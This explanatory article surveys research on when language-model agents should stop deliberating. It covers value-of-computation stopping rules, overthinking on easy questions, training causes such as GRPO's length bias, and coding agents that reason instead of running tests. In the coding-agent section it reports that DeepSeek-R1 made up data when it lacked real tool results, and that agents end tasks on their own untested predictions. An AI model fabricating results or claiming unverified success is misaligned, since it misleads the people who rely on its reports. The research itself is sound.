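# When a language-model agent should stop deliberating: over-planning on simple tasks and its remedies

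## How an agent deliberates and what it means to stop at the right time

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text piece by piece, carries out a task over several steps instead of in one reply. Such tasks include finding a product in an online shop, fixing a software bug or looking up the facts needed to answer a question. Between actions, the model can generate text for its own later use, such as an analysis of what just happened, a plan or a check on an earlier conclusion. This deliberation often improves the next action, but it also takes time and money, and past some point the improvement is no longer worth them. In the 1960s, researchers began to ask where that point lies, and their answer still shapes how the problem is posed.

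### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes an agent as essentially a model that uses tools in a loop and gets feedback from its environment. In each round of the loop, called a step, the environment (a web page, a game, a folder of code) supplies an observation, and the model may generate some reasoning before it takes an action, such as issuing a search query or a command. The action produces the next observation. The full record of steps on one task is called a trajectory.

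Unlike an action, reasoning does not directly change an agent's environment. In the format that *SAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, uses for text games, each response contains a reasoning segment and a command, and the software passes only the command to the game. The reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates while thinking or planning, matter only because the model's later outputs depend on them.

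Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known form of this pattern in *ReAct*. They let the agent write a "thought" as one of its actions. A thought is free-form text that gets no response from the environment and is only added to the model's context. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few example trajectories in which people had written their thoughts alongside their actions. For questions that needed several facts, the agent could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page or finish with an answer. A thought might split the question into two searches, or reword a search that had found nothing.

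Yao and colleagues designed ReAct to alternate strictly between thoughts and actions only in question answering and fact checking, though the name has come to stand for reasoning before every action. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, a task can take many actions, so their examples placed thoughts at a few points and let the model decide when to think.

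The thoughts helped, though modestly on the knowledge tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed them from the prompts, the share of correct answers fell from 27.4% to 25.7% on the question set HotpotQA and from 60.9% to 58.9% on the fact-checking set Fever. A frequent failure was that the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In one variant, they therefore stopped the search after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, since more steps had not improved results, and had the model reason out an answer from memory instead. Such caps are still common practice, and Anthropic lists a maximum number of iterations among the usual stopping conditions.

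Researchers disagree about how much the interleaved thoughts help. In ALFWorld tests of several GPT models, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found significantly higher success with prompts that did not interleave reasoning and action than with the original ReAct prompts. Performance stayed about the same or improved when the thoughts contained weaker or even irrelevant guidance. A sensible-looking thought before a good action is therefore poor evidence that the thought produced the action. Testing whether it did requires running the agent with and without the thought.

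### Two kinds of training

Prompting only shows a model what to do. Training changes the model itself, and two kinds of it come up throughout this subject.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example outputs. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers and trained smaller PaLM models on them. On these models, ReAct was the worst of four methods with prompting alone but the best after fine-tuning. The model learns the length of the examples as well as their content, and developers can make use of this. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that fit reasoning to the problem, describes systems trained on paired long and short solutions so that they can produce either.

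In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely. Agents often receive a score only at the end, as in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), where a checking program scores the finished trajectory. This single score covers every thought and action, so if it depends only on success, a needless plan in a successful trajectory gets the same credit as the action that solved the task.

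### The rule for stopping

The theory of when to stop thinking is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to two independent proposals from 1968. James Matheson treated a computation like a measurement, valuing it by how much it was likely to improve the decision. The statistician I. J. Good suggested using the same idea to control how a chess program searches for moves.

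Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied the idea to medicine. He imagined a system that must decide whether to treat an intensive-care patient while it is still calculating the probability of the illness. More calculation makes that probability more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath, so an answer loses value the later it comes. The net value of the calculation therefore rises, peaks and then falls, and the system should act at the peak even though its estimate is still improving. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned this into a rule. The expected value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the extra computing, and an agent should stop and act once that value is negative for every possible amount of further computing.

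Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the rule its standard form for single computations in 1991. Write V(b) for the expected value of the best available action, given what the agent currently believes, b. A computation c will change those beliefs to some b′ that the agent cannot know in advance. The value of computation is then

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

where E averages over the beliefs that might result. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as no computation has a positive one.

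Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each extra check subtracts 0.03. If a check would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.92, the expected gain of 0.02 is less than the deduction, so the agent should answer now. If it would raise the chance from 0.40 to 0.55, the expected gain is 0.15, five times the deduction, so the agent should check first. The decision also depends on how much a correct answer is worth. If it were worth 10 points, raising the chance from 0.90 to 0.92 would gain 0.20 points, and the check would be worthwhile.

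The formula also implies that a thought has value only if it might change what the agent does. If the agent would give the same answer whatever a check found, the check has no value, however thorough it is. In these terms, overthinking is reasoning past the point where it improves the result enough to justify continuing. Over-planning is overthinking in the form of needless plans, replans or checks. Underthinking is the opposite mistake, as when an agent acts at 0.40 instead of running the available check.

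### Waste and harm

Overthinking can waste resources, or it can make answers worse. In the example, the check at 0.90 is wasteful because it raises the success rate by only two points, too little to justify the resources it uses. That gain could arise if 900 of 1,000 answers were right and the check fixed 30 wrong ones but spoiled 10 right ones. If it instead fixed 10 and spoiled 30, the success rate would drop to 0.88, and the check would do harm even if it used no resources. Before subtracting the resources used, the expected gain from a check can't be negative for an ideal reasoner, but it can be for a language model.

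Reasoning can also do harm by taking too long, even when its conclusions are good. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated decisions about laboratory samples for which they could compute the best choice exactly. With no time limit, letting the model think cut its average loss against the best choice from 0.268 to 0.057 on 1,200 decisions. A higher effort level, a setting that makes a model reason more, brought no detectable further gain. High effort still raised the cost per decision by about a third, and the slowest one per cent of responses took at least 14.2 seconds, up from 8.6.

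They then imposed a deadline of 2.1 seconds, after which the system automatically rejected the sample. On a fresh set of 1,200 decisions, thinking delivered less than half the value of answering at once. Every answer with more than 400 thinking tokens missed the deadline, though these answers were worth about ten times as much as those with no thinking tokens. A repeat on 300 new decisions did not reproduce the ranking of the two modes, so the size of the damage is uncertain. The mechanism is not in doubt, though. The hard cases, where thinking was worth most, also took the longest.

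A token count alone cannot distinguish these problems from useful deliberation. The same 500 tokens may help the agent succeed, make no difference, or cause it to fail, and only comparing the results with and without them shows which.

### Why no agent can apply the rule exactly

The term E[V(b′)] is hard to compute because it depends on how likely a thought is to change the agent's mind, and in which direction. The agent can only estimate this before it has had the thought. It may also misjudge how likely its current answer is to be right. If that chance is 90% but the agent puts it at 40%, it will keep checking even though its stopping rule is sound.

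In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) worked out what it would take to decide exactly when to stop planning. Their agent, such as a Mars rover facing an approaching sandstorm, chooses at every moment between improving its plan and acting on the plan it has. They formulated this choice as a second planning problem and found that solving it takes appreciably more computation than solving the original one. Merely setting it up may require running the planner to the end, when it is too late to decide whether to stop early. Metareasoning also takes time, so the agent has to decide how much of it to do, and that decision takes time too, which leads to an infinite regress. Horvitz had noticed this regress in 1987 and concluded that designers would have to limit the effort by experience or rule of thumb.

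The usual shortcut is to look one computation ahead and continue if the expected gain from that computation alone exceeds the penalty for doing it. Hay and colleagues show that this rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. For example, a first check might raise the chance of success only from 0.40 to 0.41 but prepare a second that raises it to 0.60. The first check fails the test by itself, even though the two together gain 0.20 for a total penalty of 0.06. In their model, the rule never stops too late, because the best possible policy continues whenever the rule does.

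They also prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the running example, an agent at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, so it should make no more than about three checks on average. At 0.40, the maximum average is 20. A single unlucky case can rightly run much longer than the average, so a flat limit could stop the agent too early.

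With language models, researchers mostly estimate the value of reasoning from past cases. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) did this for single questions in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. The correct answer is known during training, so they scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability of giving that answer, minus a penalty for length. They sampled four attempts per question, kept those that scored above the question's average, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. After this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used an average of 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 when trained with a standard method that rewards only correctness. Its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9%, a difference too small to count as a gain.

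The value of further reasoning is harder to estimate for an agent, because the benefit may appear many steps later. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar with conflicting records, where reasoning longer before making an entry may prevent a mistake and later repairs. Since nobody can tell when the entry is made whether it will, the paper's training procedure runs the rest of the task twice from the same state, once with a short allowance for reasoning and once with a long one, and compares the results.

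### Three moments for setting a limit

Since the exact stopping rule is unattainable, practical methods differ mainly in when they limit deliberation, and so in what information they can use.

A limit set before the task starts is based on little more than the task description. The crudest limit is a fixed budget, which caps reasoning tokens at the same number for every decision. A finer method first estimates how large the task is. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) proposes a system called E3 that does this. E3 starts with an admittedly imperfect estimate that takes little compute, and expands the effort if the estimate proves too low.

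A limit on deliberation that is set at each step can take the latest observation into account. For example, an agent may need a new plan if it finds a door locked, but not if the door opens as expected. When training has shaped how the agent chooses whether to replan, the behaviour that governs this choice is called a planning policy. One version weighs the expected advantage of a new plan over the old one against the resources needed to make it.

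While a model is reasoning, the evidence for whether it should stop is its reasoning so far. A stopping rule ends the reasoning when some signal suggests that continuing will add nothing. Wu and colleagues describe a rule that halts once the model's uncertainty, measured as the spread of its probabilities over possible outputs, drops below a threshold. Such a rule can respond to what the model has worked out, but it cannot recover the tokens already used.

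Commercial systems combine these controls. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort level a developer chooses for a Claude model as soft guidance, under which the model thinks in some turns but not others and can also think between tool calls. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which documents the use of Claude on Amazon's cloud, adds that the model almost always thinks at the default high level but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. The maximum token setting is a hard limit on thinking and answer combined, so a long deliberation can use up the tokens needed for the answer.

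## Why models trained to reason give long answers to easy questions

OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed it in late 2024 and early 2025 reason at length before they answer, often trying several approaches and checking the result. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of the extra computation this habit uses on easy questions. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. It reached 5 within 39 tokens, then worked out the sum twelve more times by methods that included counting objects, subtraction, binary numbers and Roman numerals. The full response took 901 tokens.

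### Counting the extra solutions

Chen and colleagues defined a "solution" as any part of a response that states an answer, and used another language model to find where each one began and ended. QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions per question on ASDIV, a set of elementary-school problems, and 3.2 on MATH500, which comes from high-school competitions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.5 on ASDIV and 4.3 on MATH500. Both models therefore gave slightly more solutions to the easy questions, although the hard ones took more tokens overall (2,408 against 742 for QwQ).

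The later solutions rarely changed the outcome. Among responses that contained the right answer anywhere, more than 92% had it in the first solution. Many later solutions also repeated earlier work. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy, the thirteen solutions fell into seven groups. Across the test sets, the second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, the third was more likely to try a new one, and repetition increased again from the fourth onwards. On ASDIV, an average of 66.5% of QwQ's tokens went to solutions that introduced a new strategy, and the rest went to repeats.

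The 92% figure needs careful interpretation because Chen and colleagues had the correct answers to check against and the model did not. A check that changes nothing nine times out of ten can still be worthwhile if a mistake would be serious. Repeating the same method is harder to justify, since it may well reproduce the same mistake.

Newer models still do this. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that 41–52% of their reasoning tokens came after the model had settled on its final answer. The strongest of the five, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, produced more than half of its reasoning tokens after that point.

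Besides effort levels, developers have added automatic routing. According to *Exstill* (2026), GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model. More thinking still helps on hard problems. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

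### What the extra thoughts do

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, looked inside the surplus. They began by running Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the same questions with thinking switched on and off. These are their results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B:

| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Words without thinking | Words with thinking |
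|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, counting in years and months | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, counting in thousands of days | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, with three times as many days | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

On first-grade arithmetic, thinking made answers almost seven times as long and fixed five of 195 questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only on tasks in a narrow middle range of difficulty, and that it is wasted on trivial tasks and futile on those too hard for the model. Their own results contradict the claim about hard tasks. On the hardest date questions, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy by 37 points and the much smaller Qwen3-14B's from 0.9% to 85.7%.

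To find out what the extra words were for, they built an analysis tool called TRACE. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the reasoning into sub-thoughts, each of which proposes an answer, and to label how each relates to those before it. A sub-thought may verify the previous answer, correct it, backtrack to an earlier line of reasoning, try a new method or digress. TRACE then draws a graph with one point for each distinct answer, and merges the graphs of similar questions to show typical patterns.

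Two patterns appeared when a model proposed at least three different answers. In "Late Landing", the model's early answers are mostly wrong, and after reaching the right one it verifies it repeatedly. This was typical of Qwen3-32B and two of the other three models. In "Explorer", which was typical of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model can find the right answer at any stage, but it keeps trying alternatives and sometimes abandons the right answer.

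Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the extra reasoning helped by making the models answer after a given number of sub-thoughts. On date questions involving thousands of days, Qwen3-235B-A22B was right 63.3% of the time after eight sub-thoughts but only 52.9% when it reasoned to the end, so its extra exploration lowered its accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 84.8% after eight sub-thoughts and 83.8% at the end, so most of its extra verification was wasted.

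Even so, the waste was hard to cut. Stopping the reasoning after two consecutive verifications roughly halved the length of both models' output. Qwen3-235B-A22B kept its gain, at 62.2%, but Qwen3-32B fell to 68.9%. Allowing Qwen3-32B a third verification brought it back to 80.2%, with about 40% fewer words than full thinking. Some of the reasoning after the second verification had therefore been correcting wrong answers.

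### Separating cause from correlation

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) examines whether overthinking comes from a particular training recipe, from the training data or from reasoning training in general. Correlations, such as the one between response length and error, are poor evidence of the cause. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 maths problems from two small reasoning models. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its wrong responses were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer.

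*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that a model's longer attempts tend to be the ones it is struggling with, so a link between length and errors doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. The relationship nearly disappeared between responses that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out.

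A feature that overthinking models share may not be what makes their answers long. Changing one part of the training and measuring the effect on the answers gives better evidence, and researchers have tested some proposed causes this way much more thoroughly than others.

### Rewards that count only correctness

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the root cause of overthinking may be rewards that give full credit for a correct answer regardless of its length, but it argues for this without testing it.

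Experiments show that response length depends on what training favours. De Sabbata and colleagues' length penalty cut tokens by about a third compared with a reward for correctness alone. Chen and colleagues got a larger reduction by training on preferences. They sampled ten responses from QwQ to each training question, discarded the wrong ones, and trained the model to favour a short correct response over the longest one. In their preferred version, the short response ended after the second correct solution, which allowed one check of the first.

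This training reduced QwQ's average output on MATH500 from 2,408 to 1,331 tokens, while accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.8%. Ending the examples after the first correct solution shortened the output further, to 1,016 tokens, but accuracy fell to 91.0%. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the preferred version used almost half as many tokens and scored 43.3% instead of 46.7%. The difference is one question out of 30, which is too small to show whether the training hurt accuracy on hard problems.

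Even if penalising length shortens answers, that does not prove that the lack of a penalty made them long. A reward that ignores length permits long answers but does not by itself favour them, so something else must make answers longer. One plausible cause is training on hard questions, where longer reasoning succeeds more often and so earns more reward. Training would then strengthen habits such as rechecking, and the model would apply them to easy questions too. Another is the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

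### The length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model produces a group of answers to one question, and a checker gives each a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

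A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones. If two wrong answers each receive a penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 1,000. Among right answers, training favors short ones, because their reward is divided among fewer tokens.

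Liu, Chen and colleagues found a second bias in the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. In a group of eight answers, this division roughly doubles a question's weight when four are right and triples it when seven are right.

They tested a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that drops both divisions. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each algorithm on competition maths, rewarding only correctness. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five test sets, the Dr. GRPO model performed about as well as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

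*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the same mechanism with a different experiment. A model fine-tuned on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one fine-tuned only on right answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined. PPO is an older algorithm whose formula does not divide by answer length, but the code in all five implementations did.

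This is the best-tested mechanism, but it explains less about easy questions than it might seem to. Most answers to an easy question are right, and among right answers GRPO favours the short ones. If every answer in the group is right, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The bias can lengthen correct answers to easy questions only indirectly, if a tendency to write at length, learned from long wrong answers to hard questions, carries over.

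Later algorithms changed the weighting. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), one of them, DAPO, gives every token in every answer equal weight, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives ten times the total penalty of a wrong answer of 100. Dr. GRPO also weights tokens equally, by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of the answer's own length. *λ-GRPO* criticises such fixed rules as inflexible and lets the model learn the weighting. None of these changes rewards a model for stopping early when its answer is already right. That requires a length penalty, which many developers now use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

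### Imitation of long examples

Many models learn to reason by imitating long worked examples, often written by a larger model. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral describes adding different proportions of long reasoning examples, along with matching instructions, to the fine-tuning data of its chat models. A larger proportion improved results on science and maths benchmarks but also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking, which Mistral considered unsuitable for a general chat model.

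*π²* (2026) fine-tuned several models on reasoning examples with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and all of them then wrote longer outputs. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the increase was especially large at its low effort level. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model had a distribution of output lengths very similar to that of the larger model that taught it.

Imitation seems to lengthen answers more easily than it shortens them. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned QwQ on the shortest of its own correct responses, which averaged 27% fewer tokens than its usual ones, but its output on MATH500 became only 2% shorter. When they used the same short responses in preference training, which also showed the model a long response to avoid, its output became 22% shorter.

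Fine-tuning a model on the outputs of one that reasons at length does not always make it overthink easy questions. Zhang and colleagues tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. On first-grade arithmetic, five of them wrote 56 to 65 words of reasoning, compared with 148 to 267 for the Qwen3 models.

Some of the habit predates reasoning training. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek built R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

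### Training sets short of easy questions

Developers often remove questions that the model always answers correctly, because these produce no advantage and training on them wastes computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers restrict training to problems the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) argues that the remaining problems tend to need long solutions, so the model gets little practice at finishing quickly. The paper proposes keeping moderately easy problems in the training data to counter this.

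*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes this plausible. It applied reinforcement learning with a single question at a time and examined which of the model's internal features grew stronger. Training on questions the model always solved strengthened features linked to short, immediately resolvable reasoning. Training on very hard questions strengthened features linked to wordy connecting phrases, while easy and medium questions weakened those features. The experiment varied difficulty directly, but it measured features inside the model, so it gives only indirect evidence about answer length.

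Keeping easy questions in the training data doesn't have to limit what a model can do. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on question sets of varying difficulty. Under one prompt format, the grade-school set GSM8K gave the best final result, nearly doubling accuracy on harder tests.

### Poor judgement of difficulty

The last proposed cause is that models cannot tell when a question is easy, though they clearly respond to difficulty, since their reasoning gets longer as questions get harder. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models even have internal signals of whether an answer is correct but do not reliably use them to stop. On that account, long answers to easy questions result more from failing to stop than from failing to recognise that the question is easy.

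Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, approached the problem through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible token, and p is the probability the model gives that token. H is 0 if one token is certain, and about 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5. They took 300 maths questions at each level of difficulty, had three models answer each question ten times, and averaged the entropy over all the tokens.

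Entropy followed a U-shaped curve as difficulty increased. It was high on easy questions, even though the models usually got them right, low on medium questions, and high again on hard questions, where the models often failed. It dropped by 22–25% from easy to medium questions. Liu, Hu and colleagues interpret the high entropy on easy questions as needless uncertainty, and so as a sign of overthinking.

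*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives some support for that reading. It looked at the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each stretch of reasoning and found that the most frequent ones marked hesitation or a change of direction. But an easy question may also allow many equally good methods and wordings, and average entropy does not separate that variety from doubt about the answer. The U-shaped curve was also absent in *SmartThinker* (2025), which trains models to use tokens where they are needed and found that entropy rose with difficulty. Even where the curve appears, it is a correlation and does not establish why the models overthink.

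The remedy built on it, DiffAdapt, leaves the language model unchanged. A small neural network, called a probe, reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question but before it writes anything. The probe picks one of three strategies, each with its own prompt and token limit. "Normal" allows the full token budget and "Easy" allows 40% of it. "Hard" allows only half, on the reasoning that the model will probably fail anyway and should do so quickly.

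To train the probe, Liu, Hu and colleagues labeled a question Normal if the model was usually right with low entropy, Hard if it was often wrong, and Easy otherwise. A question that the model answers correctly with low entropy is therefore labeled Normal rather than Easy, and gets the full limit.

An idealised test ran all three strategies on each question and counted the shortest correct response, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.2% over the best single strategy. This overstates what a probe could achieve, because the test gives the model three attempts and uses the answer key to choose among them.

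The real system saved fewer tokens. Across eight benchmarks, DiffAdapt used 22.4% fewer tokens than the Normal strategy on Qwen3-4B and about 10% fewer on two other models, with similar or better accuracy. DEER, a rule that stops reasoning once the model is confident enough, used more tokens than Normal in the same tests. On models already trained to be brief, applying the Easy strategy to every question did slightly better than DiffAdapt when token limits were tight.

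The probe's success shows that a model's internal state contains usable information about a question's difficulty before reasoning begins. But the probe's performance depends on its training data. When it was trained on 30% of the data, accuracy on Qwen3-4B at the full token limit fell from 76.8% to 70.1%, a loss that Liu, Hu and colleagues call minimal. Their main results average easy and hard benchmarks together, which could hide a loss on hard questions that the model would have solved with more than half the tokens.

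## Software agents that reason instead of testing their code

A maths question usually contains everything a model needs to answer it, but a bug report does not. To fix the bug, an agent has to find out what the code does, and the surest way is to run it. Reasoning can do harm here that it can't do in arithmetic, because the agent may rely on it instead of evidence it could collect with one command.

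Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in coding agents in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback from the environment. The definition depends on how an agent uses evidence rather than how long it reasons, so an agent that declares a bug fixed after two sentences without running the code is overthinking, while one that reasons for pages and then runs a useful test is not.

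The study tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. They included reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o. Every model worked through OpenHands, a harness that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. An agent resolves an issue if the changed code passes the tests for it. The paper gives the number of trajectories as 4,018 in the abstract and 3,908 in the results section.

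### Three patterns

Cuadron and colleagues found three patterns in the trajectories:

- **Analysis paralysis:** The agent keeps elaborating its plans and carries out little of them. In one illustration, a model learns that line 10 has the wrong indentation, considers rewriting the whole class, then turns to a different problem while the same error keeps coming back.
- **Rogue actions:** After an error, the agent issues several dependent actions in one response, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
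- **Premature disengagement:** The agent ends the task on the strength of its own prediction, either because it is sure of the fix or because it has decided that it can't find one.

Only analysis paralysis necessarily involves a lot of deliberation. An agent that quits early or issues a batch of commands may have reasoned too little.

Outside software, models can also make up results instead of getting real feedback. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on writing correct plans, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. But on a test of correct tool use, R1 scored 16% and GPT-4o scored 89%. The outputs suggested that R1 tended to make up data when it had no real-time results.

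### A score for ignoring feedback

To measure overthinking, Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and score it from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 3 meant the agent always interacted with its environment, 4 to 7 meant it sometimes relied too much on its own reasoning, and 8 to 10 meant it relied completely on its own reasoning. They left the word "overthinking" out of the instructions so that Claude would not apply its own definition, and they did not tell it whether the attempt had succeeded.

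Four experts also scored 20 of the traces, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. The sample is small, and the agreement shows only that the judge applied the instructions much as people would. The instructions are narrow, so the score misses a great deal of waste. For example, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times in a row gets a score of 0 because it waits for feedback each time. For o1, whose reasoning OpenAI hides, the judge could assess only the agent's visible behaviour.

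### What the correlation shows

Models with higher average scores resolved fewer issues. Each additional point in the score was associated with a resolution rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among the others. The linear fits explained 89% and 84% of the variation, respectively. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6 rather than the "nearly three times" given in the introduction.

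Each line is fitted to only a few points, and each point is one model. The fit and significance level for the non-reasoning models are consistent with just six points. Anything that makes some models better than others, most obviously general ability, could produce such a line. Small models had some of the worst overthinking scores. Three small models fine-tuned on R1's outputs averaged 6.7, and three ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes averaged 5.0. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to understand the environment and fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures. If so, overthinking is at least as much a result of failure as a cause of it. The full-size R1 scored about the same as its base model, DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning training does not always raise the score.

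Within a single model, hard issues may cause both long reasoning and failure, as hard maths problems can. The study's cleanest comparison changes only o1's effort level. At high effort, which allows more reasoning, o1 resolved 29.1% of issues, compared with 21.0% at low effort. Its average overthinking score was also slightly lower at high effort (2.4 against 2.8), indicating a little more attention to feedback.

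Changing the interface had an even larger effect. When o1 could issue actions through OpenAI's built-in function calls instead of writing them as text, its resolution rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of what looked like overthinking may have been trouble with the text format. Cuadron and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because function calls raised o1's result on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

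### Choosing among cheap attempts

The study's practical proposal is to run o1 several times at low effort and keep the attempt with the lowest overthinking score:

| Method | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| One attempt at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| Lower-scored of two low-effort attempts | 27.3% | $800 |
| Lowest-scored of three low-effort attempts | 30.3% | $1,200 |

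Replacing one low-effort attempt with one high-effort attempt gains 8.1 points for an extra $1,000. Adding a second low-effort attempt gains 6.3 points for an extra $400, and a third gains another 3.0 points for another $400. The totals of $800 for two low-effort attempts and $1,200 for three don't include the cost of having the judge read them.

Picking one of two attempts at random would leave the expected rate at 21.0%, so the score helps identify the better one. But it might do so only by ruling out attempts in which the agent gave up, which are easy to spot and nearly always wrong. Running the project's existing tests on both attempts might work just as well, but Cuadron and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

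This method also doesn't teach an agent when to stop. The judge chooses only after every attempt has finished, so it doesn't shorten any of them. The saving comes from running low-effort attempts instead of a high-effort one, though a single high-effort attempt still beat a single low-effort one by a wide margin.

### Long runs and hard issues

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful test of the strongest agents. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) note in *What Resolve Rate Hides* that models' memorization of the benchmark and scores near its ceiling can distort the results. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare runs with one another, and several studies did so in 2026 with newer agents.

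Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested whether difficulty explains the link between long runs and failure. They collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents attempting the same 500 issues. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But among agents attempting the same issue, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed. Long runs are therefore partly a sign of hard issues. This doesn't prove that longer runs are better, because the agents that solve a given issue tend to be the stronger ones.

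How the agents spent their steps was more closely related to their success. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more issues, as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing. Agents barely adjusted either habit to the size of the required fix.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same agent on the same issue. They ran eight models four times on each issue, again through OpenHands, and ranked each set of four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while repeated viewing and editing of the same files was much more common in the more expensive runs. This is better evidence of waste, but it still doesn't show that the expensive runs could safely be cut short, because a run that makes a mistake early will also cost more.

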